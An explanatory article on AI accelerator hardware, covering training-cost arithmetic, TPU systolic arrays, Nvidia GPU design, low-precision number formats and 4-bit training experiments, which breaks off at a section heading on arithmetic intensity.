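# Hardware acceleration for neural-network training: how specialised processors trade parallelism against model size

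## What training a neural network asks of a processor

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Since the early 2010s researchers have done this work mostly on accelerators, which are processors specialised for neural-network arithmetic. The two main kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks and has run in its data centres since 2015. An accelerator is fast because it does many multiplications at once. Its owner can use that speed to run a small network very often or a large network less often.

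### A layer is a matrix multiplication

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a function that replaces any negative sum with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which are also called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has.

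A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, and computing its sums for one example takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. If the layer processes 500 examples together, their inputs also form a matrix, with one row per example. Multiplying the two matrices takes half a billion multiplications and about as many additions, all with the same million weights. The 500 examples are a batch, and 500 is the batch size. For language models, batch size is usually counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

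In a forward pass, the network runs its layers in order, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Using a trained network, called inference, requires only forward passes.

Training follows the forward pass with a backward pass and a weight update. After the forward pass, the program compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together these values form the gradient. The weight update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with a new batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically ran 250,000 such cycles per model, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

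Between matrix multiplications, a neural network performs other steps that add little arithmetic, such as rescaling numbers to keep them in a sensible range. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled one layer of BERT, an early language model built on the transformer design that most language models still use. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went on steps that do almost no arithmetic but move a lot of data in and out of memory. A count of operations therefore measures the work in a training run well, but it predicts the running time poorly unless one also knows how busy the processor stays.

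### Counting the work: six operations per parameter per token

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. Floating point is the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a processor performs per second, though many writers confusingly use "FLOPS" for both. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which is the rate when every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real job achieves.

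A simple rule gives the cost of training a transformer:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used it in 2020, and it has since become standard. The 6 comes from three matrix products that each take the same amount of arithmetic. For a batch of *n* tokens and a layer with *p* inputs and *m* outputs, *X* is the grid of inputs and *W* is the grid of the layer's *p* × *m* weights.

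1. The forward pass computes *XW*. The result has *n* × *m* entries, each a sum of *p* products, so the cost is *npm* multiplications and about as many additions: 2*npm* FLOP.
2. In the backward pass the layer receives *G*, the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. To find out how to change its own weights, it multiplies the transpose of *X* (the same grid with rows and columns swapped) by *G*. That costs another 2*npm*.
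3. The layer before it needs a gradient too. To supply one, the program multiplies *G* by the transpose of *W*, for a third 2*npm*.

The total is 6*npm*, or six operations for each weight and each token. Inference stops after the first product, so it needs only two. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the same derivation and applies it to every part of a transformer. The weight update adds little computation because it happens once per batch. It takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes over half a million tokens take about three million.

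The rule leaves out some computation, including that of attention, the transformer component that compares each token with the others in the text. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the comparisons take as much computation as everything else only once the number of tokens in the text reaches about eight times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token), or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight coding model, counts half as much computation for attention, because a model that reads from left to right needs only half of the comparisons.

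The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters each token uses.

Some training runs also do more arithmetic than the rule includes. To save memory, a program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, in *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, put the extra arithmetic at roughly 25 to 30%.

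### From operations to hours

By the rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, has a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). At 40% utilisation, one chip does about 9.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and finishes the training in 130,000 seconds, or 36 hours.

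Both hardware figures in that calculation could reasonably be different. Ironwood can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, and Yu and Berry (2026), in *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs*, say that this could in theory double its throughput, which would cut the job to 18 hours. The 40% is harder to estimate. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which Google defines as observed throughput divided by throughput at 100% of peak. It doesn't count recomputed work. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives figures of about 51% for models of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, but utilisation can be much lower in large runs.

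The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes one such run in unusual detail, so it can be used to check the whole method. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the rule, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company used 6,144 GPUs with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s each. Utilisation was 21% during steady running but averaged 18%, because the system took time to regain speed after each restart. At 18%, the arithmetic should take 15.5 days. Only 77% of the clock time went into progress that the final model kept, with the rest lost mainly to failures, recoveries and other uses of the cluster, which raises the estimate to about 20 days. The run took 21.9 days. The estimate is fairly close for a formula with one constant, but it depends on knowing the utilisation, and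 18% is less than half of what one might have guessed from small experiments.

### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the amount of work a processor finishes per second, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Doing more work in parallel raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency. As the LessWrong post *How fast can we perform a forward pass* points out, someone who runs 1,000 one-second forward passes in parallel still waits a second for any answer.

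Processing requests in larger batches produces more answers per second but can make each answer slower to arrive. In their 2017 paper on the first TPU, Jouppi and colleagues timed a network of 20 million weights from Google's own services. Its developer required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. A server CPU (central processing unit, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer) produced 5,482 answers per second with a batch of 16, at about that limit. With a batch of 64 it produced 13,194 per second, but the response time rose to 21.3 milliseconds, three times the limit. The TPU met the limit with a batch of 200, producing 225,000 answers per second. It could have produced 280,000 with a batch of 250, but with a response time of 10 milliseconds.

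Engineers often choose the batch size for inference to keep latency low, because a person is waiting for the result. They can use larger batches in training to increase throughput, since nobody is waiting for any single example. Latency still matters in training, though, because each weight update has to finish before the next forward pass can use the new weights.

### What a general-purpose processor spends its effort on

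A CPU has to run any program quickly, including programs whose next step depends on a result that has not arrived yet. For every instruction, it must fetch the instruction from memory, decode it, find the data and schedule the operation. These steps take between ten and several thousand times as much energy as a simple addition. Much of the chip's area goes to keeping instructions moving, with caches that hold copies of recently used data, circuits that predict which branch a program will take, and circuits that reorder instructions so that one slow step doesn't hold up the rest.

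Matrix multiplication needs very little of this. The sequence of operations doesn't depend on the values of the numbers, so a compiler can plan all of it in advance and a single instruction can start a large amount of arithmetic. The first TPU's 12-byte matrix-multiply instruction sent a whole batch of inputs through a systolic array, a grid of 65,536 multiply-and-add cells that could all work on every clock tick. Jouppi and colleagues left out branch prediction, instruction reordering and hardware caches. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for arithmetic units and 37% for on-chip data storage.

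The result was a peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 2.6 trillion for the Intel server CPU of the same period, from a chip no more than half the size and with about half the rated power. Google built that first TPU for inference only, and 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse for ordinary training, so the ratio doesn't carry over directly. But the CPU's floating-point peak was 1.3 TFLOP/s. Even at full utilisation, which no real job reaches, it would need almost three years for the 36-hour example above. (Some of that gap is a decade of progress in chips and not specialisation.)

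### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so the number of evaluations possible with a fixed budget of operations per second is that budget divided by twice the number of parameters. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) writes this as *k* = *C* / 2*N*, where *C* is the budget, *N* the number of parameters and *k* the number of samples. One Ironwood chip at 40% utilisation could evaluate a network of 1 billion parameters about 460,000 times per second, or one of 50 billion parameters about 9,200 times.

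Training involves the same trade-off. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the factor-of-six rule implies a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens. The 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the worked example could also train a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, or one with 100 million parameters on 200 billion tokens.

Larger models give better quality per evaluation and also learn more from each example. Kaplan and colleagues found that they reach the same loss with less data. In their fits, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% when data is plentiful, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6% when the model is big enough. Each gain disappears if the other quantity is too small, so a fixed compute budget is best divided between the two. Researchers have disagreed about how to divide it. Kaplan and colleagues would have put most of any extra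 computation into size, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of the budget. Practitioners now often start from 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the worked example, which makes parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of the budget.

That rule minimises only the compute used for training. A trained model also uses two operations per parameter for every token it processes, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that, for a model people will run many times, counting both training and inference compute favours smaller models trained on more data. It also cites studies in which a small model that generates more tokens outperforms a larger one using the same amount of inference compute.

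The value of the extra evaluations depends on whether there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, more attempts at a problem keep helping, since one success is enough. Without a checker, the most common answer has to be chosen, and further attempts soon stop helping and can make the choice worse. Games are a favourable case because the rules determine who won, so a program that plays against itself (self-play) can turn many evaluations that each take little computation into training data.

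Processor utilisation also varies with model size, which the formula does not account for. In the *Neurograf v1* runs, utilisation was about 51% for the model of 3.2 billion parameters, but only 12.4% for the one of 160 million and 41.8% for the one of 6 billion. The smallest of these needs a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that the 3.2-billion model needs, so at equal utilisation it would process tokens twenty times as fast. At the measured utilisations, it is only about five times as fast.

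## How TPUs and GPUs multiply matrices

A chip uses much more energy to read a number from a large on-chip memory than to multiply it, so an accelerator needs to use each number many times after reading it. Matrix multiplication makes this possible because every weight applies to every example in the batch and every input goes to every neuron in the layer. TPUs get this reuse from a few very large arithmetic units, and GPUs get it from hundreds of smaller ones. Both have gained much of their recent speed by using numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise but take less energy and chip area to multiply.

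### A systolic array, tick by tick

The TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each hold one weight. On every clock tick, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight and adds the product to the partial sum from above. It then passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. Its four weights fill a 2 by 2 grid with one column per neuron. The top row holds 1 and 2, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. The batch has two examples, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each example enters the top row. The second number enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it arrives at the same time as the partial sum from the top row.

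| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The finished sums leave from the bottom row: 23 and 34 for the first example, 31 and 46 for the second. The chip read each input once and used it twice, and it read each weight once and used it for both examples. It wrote no partial sums back to memory. In an array 256 cells wide, each input takes part in 256 multiplications. The first TPU had an array of that size and, according to Jouppi and colleagues (2017), read only 256 values per tick while doing up to 65,536 multiplications.

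Half of the slots in the table are idle, because the array has to fill up and drain. Larger batches reduce this waste. A batch of 100 examples would take 102 ticks on the same grid and keep the cells busy 98% of the time. In general, an array with *N* cells on each side needs *n* + 2*N* − 2 ticks for *n* examples. When *N* is 256, filling and draining add 510 ticks. The chip can avoid repeating this delay by sending the next block of numbers in directly behind the last one.

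Matrices smaller than the array leave some of its cells without useful work. A 128 by 128 weight matrix, for example, fills only a quarter of a 256 by 256 array. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore advises developers to keep matrix dimensions larger than the side of the array, and notes that the required size doubled when the side grew from 128 to 256 cells.

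### From the first TPU to TPU 8t

Google began developing the first TPU in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing demand on its data centres. The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It had 65,536 cells, each of which did one 8-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 MHz, this gave a peak of 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion, operations per second.

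The rest of the chip was there to keep the array busy. A 24 MiB buffer held inputs and intermediate results, and a further 4 MiB collected the 32-bit sums. Shifting a new block of weights into the array took 256 clock cycles, so the array had room for a second block, which could load while the first was in use. Control logic took up only 2% of the die, partly because the host server sent the instructions and a single instruction could occupy a unit for thousands of cycles.

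TPU v2, in 2017, was the first TPU that could train neural networks. Google gave it floating-point arithmetic and replaced the first chip's slow memory with HBM (high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor). It also split the chip into two cores, each with three main units. A scalar unit reads one long instruction that contains commands for the other units. The matrix unit is the systolic array. A vector unit with 128 lanes, each working on eight numbers at once, handles the steps between matrix multiplications, such as activation functions and normalisation.

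Each core also has its own on-chip vector memory, managed by software. The compiler determines in advance which data to copy from HBM and when, and a separate copying engine moves the data in the background while the core computes. A cache would instead use recent accesses to predict which data the program will need next.

Jouppi and colleagues (2026) say in their review of the training TPUs that the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training chip up to Ironwood. The table below combines their figures with those for TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

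| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) | TPU 8t (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays, 16-bit | 2 of 128 × 128 | 8 of 128 × 128 | 8 of 128 × 128 | 4 of 256 × 256 | – |
| Peak, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 46 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 | – |
| Peak, shortest format (TFLOP/s) | 46 (16-bit) | 275 (16-bit) | 459 (8-bit) | 4,614 (8-bit) | 12,600 (4-bit) |
| Vector memory (MB) | 32 | 32 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
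| HBM capacity (GB) | 16 | 32 | 96 | 192 | 216 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 | 6,528 |

(The figures for Ironwood don't quite fit together. Four 256 by 256 arrays would need a clock of 4.4 GHz to reach the 16-bit peak, twice what the 8-bit figures imply, so the chip probably has the equivalent of eight.)

From TPU v2 to Ironwood, the parts changed mostly in number and size. Peak 16-bit throughput rose fiftyfold, while HBM bandwidth rose about tenfold and vector memory only fourfold. On-chip memory lagged because its density improved more slowly than logic density. The vector unit also became more capable, with four general-purpose arithmetic units per lane instead of TPU v2's two restricted ones.

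TPU 8t continues the pattern in an extreme form. It has no more vector memory than Ironwood and slightly less memory bandwidth, and much of its higher peak comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Google says this doubles the throughput of the matrix units, which would put the 8-bit peak at about 6,300 TFLOP/s, only 37% above Ironwood's. Google also rebalanced the vector unit so that more of its work can overlap with matrix multiplication. That should help with the low-arithmetic steps that took 39% of the running time in Ivanov and colleagues' profile of BERT. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, describes the layout as very similar to past designs. It adds that not every function can use 4-bit numbers, so the chip also has to be efficient at mixed precision. (Google now sells a separate chip, TPU 8i, for running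 trained models.)

### Inside an Nvidia GPU

A GPU divides matrix multiplication among many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 192 GB of HBM and 148 SMs, spread over two pieces of silicon that software can treat as one device. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), each SM has four identical parts. Each part contains a scheduler, 16,384 registers for 32-bit numbers, a set of ordinary arithmetic units and a tensor core, which multiplies small matrices.

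The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. The hardware groups these threads into warps of 32, which normally execute the same instruction together on different data. When one warp waits for memory, the scheduler switches to another that is ready. This covers memory delays without a compiler planning every copy in advance, but only if there are enough warps to switch between.

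To multiply two large matrices, a GPU program typically goes through these steps:

1. It divides the output matrix into tiles, for example of 128 by 128 numbers, and assigns each tile to an SM.
2. The SM copies a strip of each input matrix from HBM into its own shared memory. The data pass through the L2 cache, which all the SMs share, so that an SM that needs the same strip soon afterwards may find it there.
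3. The tensor cores multiply the two strips and add the result to a running total for the tile.
4. The SM moves on to the next pair of strips. When it reaches the end, it writes the finished tile to HBM once.

With a 128 by 128 tile, each number the SM fetches takes part in 128 multiplications, so tiling gives the same kind of reuse as a systolic array.

*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) explains that a single thread can issue a large matrix instruction on Blackwell, whereas four warps had to synchronise for each one on Hopper, the previous generation. Each SM also has 256 KB of new tensor memory, which holds the running totals that used to be kept in registers. Software has to explicitly reserve, fill and release this memory, much as a TPU's compiler manages vector memory. Consumer Blackwell cards also have the new generation of tensor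 cores. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025) studied 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic on one of these cards, the GeForce RTX 5080, in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*.

Nvidia's next generation is Rubin, now entering full production. Nvidia's specifications give each Rubin GPU 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, and these peak speeds:

| Format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Assumes sparsity? |
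|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 | No |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | No |
| 4-bit, training | 35,000 | No |
| 4-bit, inference | 50,000 | Yes |

Sparsity here means skipping some multiplications. In the 2:4 pattern, the hardware keeps two out of every four neighbouring values and treats the other two as zero. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia offers this as an option for inference and says most models need no retraining to use it. The 50,000 figure is therefore unsuitable for estimating a training run. Nvidia also uses it in its headline figure of 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, whose dense training peak is 1.4 zettaFLOP/s.

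Confusion between the two kinds of peak may also have affected independent measurements. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran list a 16-bit throughput of about 1,514 TFLOP/s for the H200, a Hopper GPU. Its dense peak is about 990 TFLOP/s, so the listed figure probably doesn't represent ordinary dense arithmetic. Their comparison of a whole training job is easier to believe. The B200 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1.55 times as fast as the H200, although its dense 16-bit peak is about 2.3 times as high.

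### A few large cores or many small ones

By one count in *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, an H100 has 528 independent vector units and a TPU v5p has eight. The difference is mainly in how the arithmetic units are controlled. *How To Scale Your Model* describes a TPU core in which one scalar unit controls 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four systolic arrays. The core is efficient because very little of the chip is needed for control, but it is poorly suited to work whose steps depend on the data.

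Google argues for large cores mostly because they are easier to program. A developer with two processors that take in large blocks of data doesn't need to divide every task among hundreds of small ones, and the compiler can make the two look like one. Jouppi and colleagues also argue that the design has lasted. In 2016, simple fully connected networks made up 61% of Google's neural-network workload. Transformers now make up 74%, and they run on the basic design of a chip that Google deployed before the transformer paper was in its final form. This is reasonable evidence that a specialised chip can stay useful when networks change, although it comes from the company that makes the chip. Transformers may also have succeeded partly because they suit hardware that is good at large matrix multiplications.

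Small cores make a GPU more flexible. Its SMs can work on different tasks at the same time, a small matrix need not leave most of the chip idle, and a program can branch in ways that a TPU handles badly. This helps researchers who try out unusual network designs. However, peak speed is harder to reach, because the programmer or a tuned library has to keep more than a hundred SMs supplied with work.

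Google and Nvidia have each borrowed from the other's design. Since TPU v2, Google's training chips have included SparseCores, groups of small processors that look up scattered entries in large tables and now also help with communication between chips. They take up about 5% of the chip's area. Nvidia has enlarged its tensor cores so much that their running totals needed a separate memory.

### Number formats

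Both kinds of chip reach their highest peak speeds when they multiply numbers with few bits. Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is almost nine times its 16-bit peak, which is only 1.8 times the B200's 16-bit peak. How much of the new speed helps training therefore depends on whether networks can learn with so few bits.

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits and fraction bits. Its value is usually ±(1 + fraction) × 2^exponent. More exponent bits give a wider range of values, and more fraction bits give finer steps between neighbouring values.

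| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Google introduced BF16 with TPU v2 after finding that neural networks need range more than precision. Many gradients are tiny, and in FP16 some of them round to zero unless the program first multiplies the loss by a large factor. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it largely avoids the problem.

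Low-precision number formats work much better for multiplying than for adding up. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers, so a program that starts at 0 and adds 1 a thousand times in BF16 gets stuck at 256. TPUs therefore multiply in BF16 but keep the sums in FP32. Training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 for the same reason, since each update is small compared with the weight it changes.

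Four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. 4-bit formats therefore give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers, and the scale has to be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale as an 8-bit floating-point number, with another scale in FP32 for the whole matrix. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

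If the largest value in a block is 4.5, and we ignore the scale for the whole matrix, NVFP4 can choose a block scale of 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, which maps the largest value exactly onto 6. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 1.

| Original | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | −0.375 | 0 |

NVFP4 is more accurate for three of the five numbers, including the largest, and less accurate for one. Both formats round the smallest to zero. Outliers are the main difficulty in 4-bit training. If the block also contained a value of 200, for example, the scale would have to be so large that all five numbers would round to zero.

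### Training in 8 and 4 bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek made 8-bit training prominent with its DeepSeek-V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that an outlier affects only its own group. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) adds that the company first tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Over about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

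*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a sceptical study of 8-bit training, notes that Nvidia's tensor cores at the time added up 8-bit products with only 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek had to write its own code to move the partial sums into FP32 after every four matrix instructions. The study takes this as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods had not been stable enough to save money. That was a fair criticism of those methods, but by 2025 Nvidia described 8-bit training as widely adopted and used it as the baseline for its 4-bit work.

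That work is *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), in which Nvidia trained a model of 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia used four techniques to keep 4-bit training stable:

- It kept about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in higher precision.
- It spread outliers across neighbouring numbers with a random Hadamard transform, which multiplies both input matrices by the same orthogonal matrix *H*. Because *H*ᵀ*H* is the identity, (*HA*)ᵀ(*HB*) equals *A*ᵀ*B*, and the transform cancels out of the product. In the simplest case it turns the pair (8, 0) into (5.7, 5.7), which needs a smaller scale.
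- It scaled the weights in square blocks of 16 by 16. The backward pass uses the transpose of the weight matrix, and with square blocks the rounded weights are the same in both directions.
- It rounded gradients randomly. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding would turn every 0.1 into 0, and small gradients would never have any effect.

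Later experiments confirm that some layers need more bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged (its loss rose instead of falling) after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. Nvidia kept the last 16 of 108 layers of a 550-billion-parameter model in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

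Researchers agree less about the other techniques. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) found that, of the three matrix products in a layer, the one that computes the weight gradients is the most sensitive. Of the remedies it tested on Llama 3.1 8B, only a fixed Hadamard transform made training stable. The paper argues against adding randomness and warns that a method that works for one model may not work for another. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut the loss gap of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.94% to 0.59%, mainly by correcting for outliers.

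Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, worked on another problem, oscillation. If a weight in the master copy is close to the boundary between two 4-bit values, tiny updates can make the rounded weight jump back and forth between them. The team, from the chip company AMD, moved such weights to the nearest 4-bit value every 200 steps. 4-bit training needed 20% more steps than BF16 to reach the target loss without this adjustment, and 5% more with it. The 5% difference is a single interval between validation checks, so the true difference could be somewhat smaller or larger. The team simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older hardware, so the experiment measures accuracy but not speed.

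| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | short BF16 runs | under 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 32 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
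| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2 billion | BF16 | 0.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Nvidia had no full BF16 run of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it switched copies of the partly trained model to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and measured how much the loss improved. Wang and colleagues' run was very short, and short runs can mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

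### Do fewer bits cost accuracy?

The loss of accuracy from 4-bit training is hard to detect on benchmarks. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It did slightly better in mathematics and worse in coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects that the coding result is noise, and it could well be. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same model three times with the same 4-bit method, its coding scores varied by around 6% of their value, while the drop in Nvidia's experiment was about 5% of the 8-bit score.

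Trained models show similarly mixed results when run in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 (16-bit) and NVFP4 (4-bit) versions of one model. Both solve 52.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The 4-bit version scores 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, which tests professional tasks.

Loss is a more sensitive measure, and it does show a decline in quality. The final training loss varied by no more than 0.06% across Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs, so gaps of around 1% can't be chance. The gap also tends to widen near the end of training, when the program reduces the size of the weight updates. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for this last phase removes much of the gap.

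Making up a 1% gap in loss takes a fair amount of computation. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%, so a 1% improvement needs roughly 12% more data and a 1.5% improvement needs about 19% more. These figures are rough, and a modern model could need more data, since returns diminish as the loss approaches its floor.

That trade is worthwhile only if 4-bit arithmetic saves enough time in a complete training run. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 4-bit matrices four times as fast as BF16 ones. If matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time, as in the BERT profile, the whole job would run about 1.8 times as fast, and a 1% gap would be well worth accepting. But *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter model, gives an end-to-end speedup of only about 20% over BF16. At that speedup, a 1% gap would cancel more than half of the benefit and a 1.5%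 gap nearly all of it. The developers used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 after that, so they probably avoided most of the gap. Larger models should gain more from 4-bit arithmetic because their matrices are larger, but none of these experiments reports a speedup for one.

Stability is the other risk, because a failed run can waste far more than 20%. Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice during training. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia traced it to a change that summed some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which rounded away the smallest contributions, and going back to FP32 fixed it. The second came at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching the whole model to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not directly responsible, though it doesn't rule out damage from earlier in the run. Nvidia went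 back to an earlier checkpoint, began reducing the size of the updates sooner than planned and ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

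## Why a processor needs many examples at once

The multipliers reach the peak speeds above only if they never wait for data. An accelerator keeps a network's weights in HBM and must read them onto the chip before using them. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 neurons has 64 million weights, or 128 MB in a 16-bit format. Ironwood reads 7,300 GB/s, so it takes 17.5 microseconds to load them. At peak speed, the arithmetic for one example takes only 0.055 microseconds. Because the chip can do arithmetic while the weights are still arriving, it can process about 316 examples in the time it needs for one. With 632 examples, the layer takes about twice as long.

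The same limit applies to the whole network. Ironwood can read a network of 1 billion parameters at most 3,650 times per second, so if it evaluates one example per read, it can evaluate at most 3,650 examples per second. Reaching the 460,000 evaluations per second calculated earlier for 40% utilisation requires batches of at least 126 examples.

Reading weights also uses energy. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a floating-point operation uses a few picojoules.

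### Arithmetic intensity

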